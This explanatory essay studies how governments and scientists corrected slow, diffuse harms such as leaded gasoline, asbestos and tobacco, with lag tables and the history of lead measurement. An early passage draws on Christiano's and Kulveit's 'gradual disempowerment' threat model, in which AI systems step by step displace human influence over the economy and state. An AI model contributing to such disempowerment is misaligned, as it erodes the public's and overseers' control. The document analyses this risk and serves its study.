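# How institutions have corrected slow, diffuse harms, and what the record suggests about AI

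## What makes a harm slow and diffuse

A diffuse harm is spread so thinly across many people that no single victim has a strong reason, or clear grounds, to act against it. Many such harms are also slow, appearing years or decades after exposure. Leaded gasoline, cigarettes, asbestos and the burning of fossil fuels have all caused harm of this kind, and governments, courts and scientific bodies took a long time to respond to each. Historians, political scientists and environmental agencies have studied those responses, partly to learn why they came so late.

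Writers on AI have turned to the same record because some of them expect AI to cause harm slowly. Researchers such as Paul Christiano and Jan Kulveit have described ways in which people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, as AI systems replace them, without any sudden takeover. Kulveit calls this hypothesis gradual disempowerment. Each step might look acceptable to whoever takes it. A firm might hand its purchasing to software because the software is cheaper, and a ministry might let a model draft its rules because the drafts are good. Nobody would be hurt on any particular day. If AI does cause harm this way, lead in gasoline may be a closer precedent than a war or an industrial accident.

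### Four properties

Slow, diffuse harms share four properties to different degrees. They appear long after their cause, they are spread thinly over many people, each injury has many possible causes, and the benefits of the harmful activity go mostly to a few producers.

Latency is the time between exposure to a cause and the appearance of its damage. Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen, usually appears several decades after a worker first breathes asbestos fibres. By then the worker has often retired and the employer may no longer exist. Latency also keeps future victims from organising politically, because they do not yet know they will be harmed. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a chapter from a textbook on political analysis, gives the example of future victims of gun violence, who have an obvious common interest but do not know who they are.

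A harm spread thinly across many people is hard to notice even while it is happening. At the exposures common in the 1970s, lead from car exhaust lowered the average child's IQ by a few points. No parent can tell that a child who scores 100 would otherwise have scored 103. But across a whole country, a drop of that size leaves many more children with scores low enough to need special help in school.

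Most of the injuries also have other possible causes. People who never smoked get lung cancer, and heart disease has many causes besides cigarettes, so a doctor can rarely say what made a particular patient ill. Researchers have to compare large groups to detect the harm. Asbestos is a partial exception because mesothelioma is so rare without exposure to it that the diagnosis nearly identifies the cause.

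The gains from a slow, diffuse harm go to a few producers, who know what they would lose if the harm were corrected. For example, only a handful of companies made the lead additive for gasoline. Climate change fits this description less well because, although coal, oil and gas companies earn the profits, billions of people also get heat and transport from the fuel.

Harms with these properties attract little attention. In *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor*, Nixon (2011) blamed news media that favour spectacle and politicians who face election every two or four years and gain nothing from preventing damage decades away. Nixon says many of these politicians treat environmental action as critical but not urgent. Nixon is a literary scholar who argues from examples and did not measure coverage or votes, so this is a plausible explanation rather than a finding.

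The crisis-management scholars Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020) reached a similar view in *Hiding in Plain Sight*. They described the "creeping crisis", a threat that builds slowly, produces small precursor events, and gets too little response from the authorities. They mainly argued that the threat and the attention to it develop separately. Officials may deal well with a symptom, but public concern then drops while the underlying cause keeps building. Slowness has one advantage in their view, because it gives authorities time to act, provided they realise that time is running out.

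### Why a large loss can go unopposed

Attention alone would not solve the problem. Suppose that a policy costs each of 100 million people $10 a year and gives the resulting $1 billion to five firms, $200 million each, and that a $20 million campaign would win the argument for either side if the other stayed quiet. The campaign would return fifty times its cost to the public as a whole, but one person who paid for it alone would spend $20 million to save $10. If everyone shared the bill, it would come to 20 cents each. Each person would still do better by keeping the 20 cents, because one contribution would not decide whether the campaign succeeded, and people who hadn't paid would also save the $10 if it did. Any one of the firms could pay the whole $20 million and still be $180 million ahead.

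The economist Mancur Olson made this argument in general form in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Ending a shared harm is a public good because everyone affected benefits, whether or not they helped. Olson concluded that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not voluntarily act for their common interest, even when they all agree on the goal and how to reach it. This implies that victims of a diffuse harm may fail to act even after scientists have fully explained the harm to them.

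Olson argued that a group can act in its common interest if it is small or if it has what he called selective incentives, rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributes. In an entry for an economics dictionary, *collective action* (2008), Olson explained the effect of size: in a group of ten identical members each gets a tenth of the benefit of acting, and in a group of a million each gets a millionth. Unions that make membership a condition of employment have selective incentives, and so do professional associations that offer their members insurance and certification. Consumers mostly have none. Olson's 1965 book ends with the "forgotten groups" who "suffer in silence", including consumers, taxpayers and migrant farm workers.

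The American sugar programme, which keeps domestic prices high by limiting supply and imports, comes close to the invented figures. *Sugar Program* (2023), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, reviews studies of its effects. Some of the studies put the cost to consumers at $2.5 billion to $3.5 billion a year, or roughly $7 to $10 for each US resident, while producers gain an estimated $1.4 billion to $2.7 billion. The losses exceed the gains by about $1 billion, yet Congress has repeatedly renewed the programme since 1981. The losses are not entirely diffuse, because food manufacturers also pay the higher price and have their own trade groups.

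The political scientist James Q. Wilson built a typology of politics on the same contrast. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few or on many, and gave each combination a name:

| Who gains | Who pays | Wilson's name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few | Many | Client politics | A tax loophole for one industry |
| Many | A few | Entrepreneurial politics | Car safety rules |
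| A few | A few others | Interest group politics | Rules for disputes between unions and employers |
| Many | Many | Majoritarian politics | Social security |

A lax rule for a harmful product is a case of client politics, and a strict rule is a case of entrepreneurial politics, so correcting a diffuse harm means moving the issue from one row of the table to the other. Gustavsson's *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (1980) describes what Wilson expected in each case. Under client politics, the industry keeps a low profile to avoid provoking the people who bear the burden into organising, and it gains strong influence over the agency that regulates it. Under entrepreneurial politics, legislators win publicity by attacking an evil, preferably one they can link to a particular company or victim. They have little reason to compromise, and the resulting law may owe as much to the campaign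 as to any analysis of the problem. Wilson thought that major new policies usually had to wait for a change in public opinion, which might come from a dramatic event, unusual leadership, a new political elite or the gradual spread of ideas through the media.

How the typology classifies an issue depends on the baseline, and Gustavsson pointed out that Wilson never settled whether to measure costs and benefits from the existing situation or from one without any intervention. A ban on lead additives looks like a cost to refiners if the baseline is the existing market, but if the baseline is clean air, the ban only ends a cost that refiners had put on everyone else. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* objects instead that politics itself decides who bears the costs, so the chapter sorts issues by whether each side has an effective organisation.

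A more serious difficulty is that, on Olson's reasoning, strict environmental law should hardly exist, because its costs fall on well-organised companies while its benefits are spread thinly across the public. Yet the United States passed a great deal of it from 1970 on and enforced it. In his 1998 essay *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics*, Melnick judged Olson's model "not so much wrong as seriously incomplete". Environmental groups lived on foundation grants, legal fees they won in court and small gifts from members who believed in the cause. They also learned from the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, who never organised consumers but publicly labelled votes in Congress as for or against them. Challengers could use the label at the next election, and after this had happened a few times, the threat alone was often enough to sway legislators. Olson had allowed for this in a footnote,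 where he wrote that voting takes so little effort that many people disregard it. Someone who would never send 20 cents to a campaign may therefore still vote against a legislator who has been publicly listed as a friend of polluters.

Industry sometimes helps as well. American makers of chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that thin the ozone layer, endorsed an international treaty against these chemicals once they saw that they could profit from it. Melnick noted that their support came late and that Congress eventually taxed away the windfall.

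Olson's argument therefore explains why inaction is the usual starting point, and Melnick's evidence shows that campaigners can overcome it. However, Melnick credited their success to favourable conditions, namely active courts, divided government and a press that had turned adversarial after Vietnam and Watergate. The public could also see and smell smog. Lead in a child's blood is invisible, so campaigners against it first need someone to measure it.

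### The seven cases

Refiners began adding tetraethyl lead to gasoline in the 1920s to stop engines from knocking. The exhaust spread lead through air, dust and soil, and exposure to it damaged children's brains and raised adults' risk of heart disease. No country now sells leaded gasoline for ordinary cars, but many small piston-engine aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

Cigarettes cause lung cancer, heart disease and chronic lung disease in smokers, and some of the same illnesses in people who breathe secondhand smoke. Smoking has fallen a long way in most rich countries, but cigarettes remain legal almost everywhere and tobacco still kills millions of people a year.

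Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that builders and manufacturers used for insulation, cement and brake linings. Its fibres scar the lungs and cause lung cancer and mesothelioma. Dozens of countries have banned it, but others still mine and use it, and much remains in old buildings.

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants and spray-can propellants, and to make foam. The chemicals drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Countries have ended nearly all production under the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that the American manufacturers came to support, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

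Opioid painkillers relieve severe pain and are highly addictive. American doctors began prescribing far more of them in the late 1990s, after manufacturers played down the risk of addiction. Many users later moved to heroin and illicit fentanyl. Deaths have fallen from their peak, but opioid overdoses still kill tens of thousands of Americans a year.

Climate change comes mainly from burning coal, oil and gas, which releases carbon dioxide. The carbon dioxide traps heat, which raises sea levels and makes heatwaves and heavy rain more severe. Most governments have set targets for cutting emissions, and renewable power has become cheap, but the amount of carbon dioxide in the air is still rising.

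Thalidomide was a sedative sold in dozens of countries in the late 1950s and early 1960s. Many women took it for morning sickness, and it caused severe malformations, mostly of the arms and legs, in more than 10,000 babies. Unlike the other six cases, this harm was fast and visible. The injury appeared within months of exposure, anyone could see it, and it was otherwise very rare.

All seven hazards proved to be real, so they cannot show how often early warnings turn out to be mistaken. Most of the cases in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) have the same limitation. These cases, which include lead in gasoline, second-hand smoke and climate change, are also false negatives, meaning that someone gave an early warning and nobody took preventive action.

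### The stages of correction

Correcting a slow harm involves six stages: warning, measurement, attribution, decision, compliance and recovery. A warning is a plausible, documented statement by a competent observer that a product may do harm. Public health experts gave one about leaded gasoline in the 1920s. Measurement came when researchers found reliable ways to track lead in air and blood. Attribution is general scientific acceptance that the product causes the damage, and for lead it rested largely on studies comparing children with higher and lower exposures. The decision is the first binding rule aimed at the harm. Compliance takes longer because refiners must rebuild plants and drivers must replace old cars before exposure nearly ends. Recovery is the end of the damage, and it is still incomplete for lead, which remains in the soil beside old roads and in the bones of adults who grew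 up near them.

This scheme resembles the questions the Agency put to its experts for the first volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001). The Agency asked them to date the early warnings in each case, analyse how people used or ignored the information, and describe the costs and benefits that followed.

The stages do not always come in order. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had settled what was causing the Antarctic ozone hole. The main obstacle also varies by stage. Latency mostly delays measurement, since for years there is little damage to count, and other possible causes delay attribution. The collective-action problem most affects the decision, when a few producers face a large and certain loss and most of the people who would gain don't know a decision is being made.

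## How long correction took

Correction time can be divided into four lags. The recognition lag runs from the warning to scientific acceptance, the decision lag from acceptance to the first binding rule, the compliance lag from that rule to the point when exposure has nearly ended, and the recovery lag from that point to the end of the damage.

| Case | Early warning | Scientific acceptance | First binding rule | Near-end of exposure | Expected recovery |
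|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded gasoline | 1922, US | 1979, US | 1973, US | 1996, US | No date, US |
| Asbestos | 1898, Britain | 1930, Britain | 1931, Britain | 1999, Britain | About 2050, Britain |
| Tobacco | 1939, Germany | 1964, US | 1965, US | Not reached, US | No date, US |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | 1974, US | 1988, international | 1978, US | 2010, worldwide | About 2066, Antarctica |
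| Thalidomide | 1961, West Germany | 1962, West Germany | 1962, US | 1962, Japan | 1963, Japan |
| Opioids | 2000, US | 2011, US | 2012, US | Not reached, US | No date, US |
| Climate change | 1965, US | 1995, international | 1990, Finland | Not reached, worldwide | Centuries after emissions stop, worldwide |

Subtracting the dates gives the lags in years. A negative decision lag means that the first rule came before scientists generally agreed.

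| Case | Recognition | Decision | Compliance | Recovery | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded gasoline | 57 | −6 | 23 | 30 so far | Recognition |
| Asbestos | 32 | 1 | 68 | About 51 | Compliance |
| Tobacco | 25 | 1 | 61 so far | Not begun | Compliance |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | 14 | −10 | 32 | About 56 | Recovery |
| Thalidomide | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | None above a year |
| Opioids | 11 | 1 | 14 so far | Not begun | Compliance |
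| Climate change | 30 | −5 | 36 so far | Not begun | Compliance so far |

Some of these dates are easier to defend than others. The tobacco entry starts with a German study that compared lung cancer patients with healthy people, and it dates acceptance to the US Surgeon General's 1964 report. Congress required warnings on cigarette packs a year later. For ozone, two chemists published the warning in 1974, the United States banned most spray cans containing the chemicals in 1978, and an international panel confirmed the damage in 1988. The climate entry runs from a report by President Johnson's science advisers to the UN climate panel's finding of a "discernible human influence", with Finland's carbon tax in between. The opioid dates are the hardest to defend. They mark a federal prosecutor's letter to doctors in Maine, the national health agency's description of painkiller overdoses as an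 epidemic, and a compulsory safety programme for makers of long-acting opioids. Thalidomide's makers withdrew it in most countries before any new law required them to.

Recovery here means that new injuries have nearly stopped, because people harmed by thalidomide or lead live with the damage for life. For lead and asbestos, the date of the final ban is used as the near-end of exposure, though most exposure had ended a decade or more earlier.

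The decision lags are surprisingly short. The first rule never came more than about a year after acceptance, and in three cases it came before. But most of the first rules were weak. Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's 2001 report, describes how the British regulations of 1931 covered dust in only some parts of manufacturing and left out the builders and insulation workers who faced the greater risk. Inspectors brought two prosecutions under them between 1931 and 1968. New regulations in 1969 still took no account of cancer, and the government tightened the limits several more times before it banned all asbestos. So the decision was a series of decisions, spread over the 68 years listed as compliance in the table, and producers with a lot to lose could fight each one.

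### How the "Late lessons" reports dated their cases

The outside experts who wrote the two "Late lessons" reports looked for the first plausible warning in each case. For the 2001 volume, they had to judge decisions by the "spirit of the times" and not with hindsight, according to edie's news report *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. Contributors to the 2013 volume received seven structuring questions, and specialists reviewed their chapters.

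These dates are expert judgements, and some of the experts had been involved in the cases they wrote about. The Agency chose people who had already studied their case extensively. Herbert Needleman, who co-wrote the chapter on lead, had led the 1979 study of children's teeth used above to date acceptance. David Gee had visited British asbestos factories as a trade union safety adviser. Experts like these know the documents well, but they have reason to favour an early date for the warning.

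How long correction took for asbestos depends on which warning counts as the first. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust had injured workers' lungs and that its particles looked sharp and jagged under a microscope. Gee and Greenberg count this as the warning even though Deane was not a doctor, because she was a competent observer and the government already had her report. A stricter historian might start from the official inquiry of 1930, which examined 363 workers and found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66% of those with 20 years or more in the job. That would shorten the total by 32 years. The Agency acknowledged that its 1974 date for the ozone warning was also open to argument, since important clues may have gone unnoticed before then.

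Acceptance is harder to date than a warning because no single document settles it, and one product may cause several diseases that are recognized in different years. In a 2013 presentation, the Agency dated the recognition of asbestosis to 1929, lung cancer from asbestos to 1954 and mesothelioma to 1959. It dated the link between tobacco and lung cancer to 1951. Using that date shortens tobacco's recognition lag from 25 years to 12 and lengthens its decision lag from one year to 14. The total from warning to rule remains 26 years, so it is more reliable than either lag.

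### Leaded gasoline: 50 years or 100

Mansfield Clark, a chemistry professor, warned the US Public Health Service in 1922 that lead dust from exhausts would probably hang low over busy streets. The Surgeon General passed the question to General Motors. Its chief chemist replied that the average street would probably be free of detectable lead, but conceded that the company had no experimental data. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, by Needleman and Gee, reports a prediction that the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson made at a May 1925 conference in Washington. He said that poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded gasoline would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government noticed.

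The conference led to an expert committee, which spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. In 1926 it found no good grounds for a ban, provided that regulations controlled the fuel. It also cautioned that longer exposure might still cause chronic disease and urged the government to keep investigating, but the Public Health Service never did. For the next 40 years the additive's manufacturer and General Motors paid for all the research on it. Nobody independent was looking for the harm during most of that time, so the long delay in recognizing it is weak evidence that it was hard to find.

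The first American rules on leaded gasoline were meant partly to protect cars' exhaust equipment and partly to protect health. General Motors announced in 1970 that it would fit catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases but are destroyed by lead. The Environmental Protection Agency then required filling stations to offer a lead-free pump, mainly to protect the converters, as the public health researchers Wilson and Horrocks recount in *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline* (2008). This is partly why the first rule came before Needleman's study. The agency's 1973 rule limiting lead in the remaining gasoline followed growing evidence of harm to health. The United States banned leaded fuel for road vehicles in 1996, and the last filling stations in the world to sell it, in Algeria, stopped in July 2021.

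The years that correction took therefore depend on where the count begins and ends:

| Start | First US limit on lead, 1973 | US road-vehicle ban, 1996 | Last sales, Algeria, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark's warning, 1922 | 51 | 74 | 99 |
| Washington conference, 1925 | 48 | 71 | 96 |

Needleman and Gee give 50 to 70 years, counting from the 1925 conference to the phase-outs of leaded fuel in the United States and Europe. A figure near 50 is better for measuring how long a government took to respond, and one near 100 for measuring how long children somewhere in the world kept breathing the exhaust. Comparisons between lead and other harms often go wrong because one writer stops counting at the first rule and another at the last sale.

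### Late adopters

New Zealand's officials mostly did not skip the recognition lag, although a country that acts late could in principle do so by using research from elsewhere. The government's Clean Air Council called for a phase-down of lead in gasoline in 1974, when the country's gasoline contained 0.84 grams of lead per litre, the highest level in the world, but leaded gasoline stayed on sale until 1996.

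Much of the argument in between was about whether foreign evidence applied to New Zealand. In 1980 the health minister told Parliament that children living beside an Auckland motorway had no more lead in their blood than children in three other places. Two of those places had their own sources of lead: one was a suburb of old houses with lead paint, and the other was near a battery factory. In the third, a new estate on former farmland, the researchers had found significantly lower levels. When an opposition member tried to legislate for unleaded gasoline in 1982, government members praised the purity of New Zealand's air, although lead levels in central Auckland and Christchurch consistently exceeded the American standard. In 1983 the Ministry of Energy argued against acting until a national survey of blood lead had shown a need.

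New Zealand's new government decided in 1984 to introduce unleaded gasoline, and the phase-out of lead began in 1986, 14 years after the first American rule. Even then, the energy minister publicly doubted that the higher-octane grade needed further lead cuts. In 1988, two long-term studies of New Zealand children linked lead to behaviour problems and poor school performance, but leaded gasoline stayed on sale until 1996. Wilson and Horrocks blame the delay on lobbying by the additive's supplier, officials' lack of technical expertise and the absence of a single agency in charge. Their account comes from official archives, and they favour earlier action on pollutants generally, but the dates support them. Some of the delay was practical, because the country's only refinery needed rebuilding. Japan moved much faster. It began selling unleaded gasoline in 1972, and by 1981 less than 3% of the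 gasoline sold there contained lead.

Poorer countries took longer still. When the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and its partners began a worldwide campaign in 2002, 117 countries still used leaded gasoline. The campaign helped governments test blood, upgrade refineries and overcome resistance from fuel dealers. Sub-Saharan Africa finished its phase-out in 2006, but the worldwide phase-out ended more than 12 years after the campaign's original deadline, the end of 2008. UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) states that most high-income countries had prohibited the fuel by the 1980s. That is too early, since the American and New Zealand bans date from 1996 and a European treaty scheduled the fuel's phase-out for 1998 to 2005.

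UNEP also estimated that ending leaded gasoline prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths and saves $2.45 trillion a year. The dollar figure came from a 2010 study led by scientists at California State University, Northridge, according to Dawn's *Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings*. It includes savings from better health, lower medical costs and less crime. The total is uncertain because lead's effect on crime is more disputed than its effect on children's intelligence. The total also covers the whole worldwide phase-out, most of which happened well before Algeria's last sale.

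### Harm already committed

Latency also makes much of the harm unavoidable before anyone can see it. Suppose a product fatally injures 1,000 people a year and each of them falls ill 40 years later. When the first cases appear, 40,000 people already carry the injury. A government that banned the product that day would still see 1,000 new cases a year for the next 40 years. If it took 20 years to act, the number of people injured would reach 60,000.

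A long delay between injury and illness hides much more harm when injuries are increasing. If people fell ill 40 years after being injured, and the number injured started at 1,000 a year and doubled every decade, 16,000 people a year would be getting injured by the time the first 1,000 fell ill. More than 200,000 would already have been injured. Officials counting new patients that year would see only one-sixteenth of the number being injured.

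British asbestos is a good test because Britain has counted mesothelioma deaths since 1968. There were 153 that year. With an average latency of about 40 years, the constant model would have put the number of deaths already unavoidable at 153 × 40, or about 6,000. *The expected burden of mesothelioma mortality in Great Britain* (Hodgson, McElvenny and colleagues, 2005) projected about 90,000 deaths between 1968 and 2050, 65,000 of them after 2001. Some of those people first inhaled asbestos after 1968, but the paper estimated that exposure peaked in the 1960s, so a large share of the deaths was already unavoidable by 1968.

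The simple model fails here because it assumes constant exposure. Imports of raw asbestos had risen more than sevenfold from their 1930 level, according to the British Safety Council's *Weighing up our past mistakes in regulating asbestos*, but the deaths in 1968 reflected the much smaller industry of decades before. Multiplying the later peak of about 2,500 deaths a year by 40 years gives 100,000, which is close to the projected total. The match is partly luck, since exposure did not stay at its peak for 40 years.

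Hodgson and colleagues used the deaths to infer how exposure had risen and fallen, and their result broadly matched the record of brown and blue asbestos imports. They predicted a peak of 1,950 to 2,450 deaths a year between 2011 and 2015. The Health and Safety Executive's *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2026* (2026) gives an actual average of 2,508 for 2011 to 2020, slightly above that range and about ten times the level of the early 1970s. Deaths fell to 2,146 in 2024. Gee and Greenberg relied on an older forecast of 2,700 to 3,300 deaths a year among men alone, but the actual average for men was 2,091. One forecast was too low and the other too high, but deaths clearly peaked about half a century after exposure did.

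Gilham, Rake and colleagues found in *Past and current asbestos exposure and future mesothelioma risks in Britain* (2018) that almost all recent British cases of mesothelioma come from exposure to asbestos before 1980. Only three of the 2,542 people who died of the disease in 2015 were born after 1975. Other countries show a similar delay. *Projecting future mortality risk of pleural mesothelioma in Italy (2020–2034)* cites a forecast that deaths from the disease in Denmark, which banned asbestos in 1980, would peak in 2015.

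Latency also gives producers and regulators a recurring reason to wait. Gee and Greenberg call it the "latency lacuna": by the time studies show that past exposure was dangerous, factories have usually become cleaner, and nobody can prove for another 20 to 40 years that the new, lower exposure is harmful. A doctor told a British inquiry in 1906 that dust control had made asbestos disease less likely, and others repeated the argument for most of the century.

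Acting sooner would still have prevented many of the deaths. A Dutch study for Greenpeace estimated that banning asbestos in 1965, when most experts accepted its link with mesothelioma, would have spared 34,000 of the 52,600 victims expected between 1969 and 2030. The Netherlands banned it in 1993. Forecasts from that period tended to run high, so the proportions are more useful than the totals: a 1965 ban would have spared about two-thirds of the victims and come too late for the rest. By contrast, children's blood lead fell quickly once gasoline contained less lead, so each year of delay mostly harmed the children growing up in that year.

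## How invisible harms were measured

To find out whether lead harms people, researchers need to compare people who have more of it in their bodies with people who have less. For most of the twentieth century that was hard, because lead from paint, solder, pottery and car exhaust had reached nearly everyone. It had also reached the laboratories, where samples picked up more lead before anyone could measure them. Researchers lacked a baseline, the amount of lead a body contains when there is no pollution, so an average reading looked healthy.

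### Kehoe's control groups

Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist whose laboratory was funded by the makers of the lead additive, ran into this problem in his first study. After workers at a plant in Dayton, Ohio, died from handling the additive, General Motors asked Kehoe to investigate. He compared men who handled it with men who had other jobs in the same plant. He found lead in the second group too and concluded that lead was a normal part of the human body (Needleman, 1998, *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*).

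Critics at the 1925 Washington conference pointed out that everyone in the plant might be breathing the fumes. Kehoe eventually accepted this and looked for people who lived far from any industry. He chose two farming villages in Mexico that had no mines, lead paint, piped water or canned food, and sampled the villagers, who excreted about 0.14 milligrams of lead a day, compared with 0.33 for Americans. Kehoe inferred that much of the lead Americans swallowed came naturally from soil and water.

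The villagers, however, cooked and ate from lead-glazed pottery. Kehoe knew this from testing the dishes, but he reasoned that lead glazes were ancient and so did not count as a modern exposure. Even if he was right about the glaze, the villagers' lead was not natural, so he had replaced one exposed control group with another.

In *The Metabolism of Lead in Man in Health and Disease* (1961), a set of lectures given in 1960, Kehoe used "normal" for people who were not definitely ill and had no special exposure to lead. He conceded that any such definition was somewhat arbitrary. He had hoped to find a coral island free of lead, but the coral contained it too. His tables listed up to 360 milligrams of lead per kilogram of soil in urban Cincinnati, compared with at most 30 in the virgin soils he had sampled abroad. So Kehoe knew that modern life added lead to the environment, but he mistakenly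 assumed that a common level was harmless.

Bellinger and Bellinger, in a history of lead policy, argue that lead was so widespread that it distorted ideas of a normal blood lead level, and that the idea of a disease without obvious symptoms was still new. In the 1960s, American health officials regarded a child's blood lead as elevated only at 60 micrograms per decilitre or above, several times the levels at which researchers later found damage.

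### How an exposed control group hides a harm

Suppose that a disease strikes 2% of people who have no industrial lead in their bodies, 8% of ordinary city residents and 10% of lead workers. The apparent danger of the work depends on whom the researcher compares the workers with:

| Comparison group | Its risk | Workers' relative risk | Workers' extra risk | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
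| People without industrial lead | 2% | 5 | 8 points | About 135 |
| City residents | 8% | 1.25 | 2 points | About 3,200 |

The last column gives the number of people a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Using an exposed control group cuts the relative risk from 5 to 1.25, and the study then needs more than 20 times as many people. The government's 1926 expert committee examined 252 people in all, so it could easily have missed an effect of this size.

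The city comparison also misses most of the victims. If the city has 1,000 lead workers and a million other residents, lead causes 80 cases among the workers and 60,000 among the other residents. A researcher who uses those residents as controls would attribute only 20 cases to lead.

### Patterson's clean measurements

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), came across the missing baseline while using lead isotopes to date the Earth. His chemicals and samples contained far more lead than he expected from theory. He built a laboratory with filtered air and purified water, and made everyone in it wear gowns and masks. After removing the contamination, he began to ask where it came from.

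Patterson published his first estimates of natural lead levels in 1965. *Lead*, a Caltech magazine article from that October, reports his estimate that a city dweller absorbed about 31 micrograms of lead a day from food, water and air, compared with about 1 in an unpolluted world. The typical body held about 100 times its natural amount of lead. Average blood lead was already between a third and a half of the level doctors recognized as poisoning.

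Patterson proposed calling the lead levels then common in people "typical" and keeping "natural" for levels that existed before people began polluting. He had not yet measured an uncontaminated person, so he inferred the natural levels from the behaviour of chemically related metals. Kehoe, who reviewed the paper for the journal, called these inferences naive but recommended publishing it so that readers could see its faults. Needleman, who tells this story, may favour Patterson because he admired him and had fought the lead industry himself, but later measurements mostly supported Patterson.

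Lead from different ores contains different proportions of isotopes, which gave one rough clue to its source. Patterson and his colleagues found the same proportions in Los Angeles air, San Diego gasoline and snow on a remote Californian mountain, but different proportions in lead that had settled on the nearby ocean floor in prehistoric times.

Polar ice gave a more direct record, because each year's snow buries the last. In 1969 Patterson and two colleagues reported that lead in Greenland's ice had risen about 300-fold in 3,000 years. Other researchers then found high levels in ice that was centuries old, which suggested that much of the lead was natural. Ng and Patterson tested this by chiselling away ancient ice cores in layers, from the outside in (*Natural concentrations of lead in ancient Arctic and Antarctic ice*, 1981). In the Greenland cores, lead fell from about a million nanograms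 per kilogram at the surface to about 1.4 at the centre, which showed that the high readings in old ice had come from contamination. Some contamination had reached even the centre, so the original level was probably lower still.

The same kind of error had affected tests of food. A government laboratory had measured 400 nanograms of lead per gram in fresh tuna and 700 in canned tuna, which made canning look like a minor source. Settle and Patterson, in *Lead in Albacore* (1980), found 0.3 in the fresh fish and 1,400 in the canned. Canning had multiplied the lead by more than 4,000, but contamination in the government laboratory had hidden nearly all of the increase.

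Settle and Patterson also reported that typical Americans' skeletons contained about 500 times as much lead as those of Peruvians who lived 1,800 years ago. Patterson, Shirahata and Ericson warned in *Lead in ancient human bones and its relevance to historical developments* that buried bone takes up lead from damp soil, which would make ancient people look more polluted than they were. *Bone analysis*, a study of mummified Greenlanders, provides a check. It found levels similar to the lowest ones measured in ancient Nubians and Peruvians. Erel, Pinhasi and colleagues (2021), in *Lead in Archeological Human Bones Reflecting Historical Changes in Lead Production*, measured bones from 12,000 years of Italian history and found that lead in people closely followed world lead production. The exact multiple for modern people is uncertain, but no plausible correction would make the level Kehoe called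 normal a natural one.

### Lead in children's teeth

Patterson had shown that people carried unnatural amounts of lead, but not that these amounts harmed them. Herbert Needleman looked for such harm in schoolchildren. Blood mostly reflects exposure in the past few weeks, so a blood test at age seven can miss lead that a child swallowed at two. Teeth store lead for years, so Needleman's team collected baby teeth from first and second graders in two towns near Boston.

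In its 1979 paper, the team compared 58 children whose teeth contained the most lead with 100 whose teeth contained the least. None had been diagnosed with lead poisoning. The high-lead group scored about 4.5 points lower on an IQ test, after adjustment for differences such as the parents' IQ and education. Teachers had also rated the behaviour of 2,146 children without knowing their lead levels, and the share rated distractible or disorganized rose with each higher level of lead. The low-lead children had grown up with leaded gasoline too, so the comparison probably understated the full effect of lead.

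Industry representatives called a loss of about five IQ points small. If IQ follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, lowering every score by five points raises the share of children below 70 from about 2.3% to 4.8% and reduces the share above 130 from 2.3% to 1%.

The psychologist Claire Ernhart, who had also studied lead and children's development, disputed Needleman's statistics. She argued that he had not properly accounted for the children's ages and family backgrounds, had excluded children on unclear grounds, and had tested so many outcomes that some would look significant by chance. In 1983 a panel advising the Environmental Protection Agency decided that neither Needleman's study nor Ernhart's could settle the question. Needleman reanalysed his data, and the agency relied on the results in its 1986 review of lead.

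In 1991, Ernhart and another psychologist, Sandra Scarr, accused Needleman of misconduct in a complaint to federal officials. Both had examined his data as experts for the defence in a lawsuit over lead pollution. The University of Pittsburgh held a public hearing and cleared him in 1992. The federal research integrity office also cleared him of misconduct in 1994, although it found errors in the work.

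Other studies settled the scientific question in Needleman's favour. In 2005 Bruce Lanphear and colleagues combined data on 1,333 children from seven long-term studies, including the one Ernhart had led in Cleveland. They estimated that a rise in blood lead from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per decilitre was associated with a loss of 3.9 IQ points. Ernhart was still right that a single study with 158 children in its main comparison could not settle the question alone.

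### The fall in Americans' blood lead

A change in exposure can reveal the exposure's effects even when everyone has been exposed. Between 1976 and 1980, a national health survey took blood from a representative sample of Americans aged six months to 74 years. Refiners were adding less lead to gasoline every year because newer cars needed unleaded fuel and federal limits on lead were tightening.

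*Blood-Lead Levels in U.S. Population*, an early report from CDC, the US public health agency, on the survey, shows that average blood lead fell by 36.7%, from 15.8 micrograms per decilitre in February 1976 to 10.0 in February 1980. Levels fell in both sexes and in every race and age group. The analysts checked whether the incomes of the people sampled, their home areas, the season, laboratory error or chance could explain the drop, and found that none did. Over the same years, the amount of lead that refiners put into gasoline fell by 50%, according to Needleman and Gee.

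Lead in gasoline and lead in people's blood fell closely together over the four years, and gasoline was the source of lead that had changed most visibly. The drop was also difficult to explain if most of the lead in people's blood was natural, since the soil had not changed. Still, the correlation does not prove that gasoline was the cause, and some other sources of lead may have been shrinking too.

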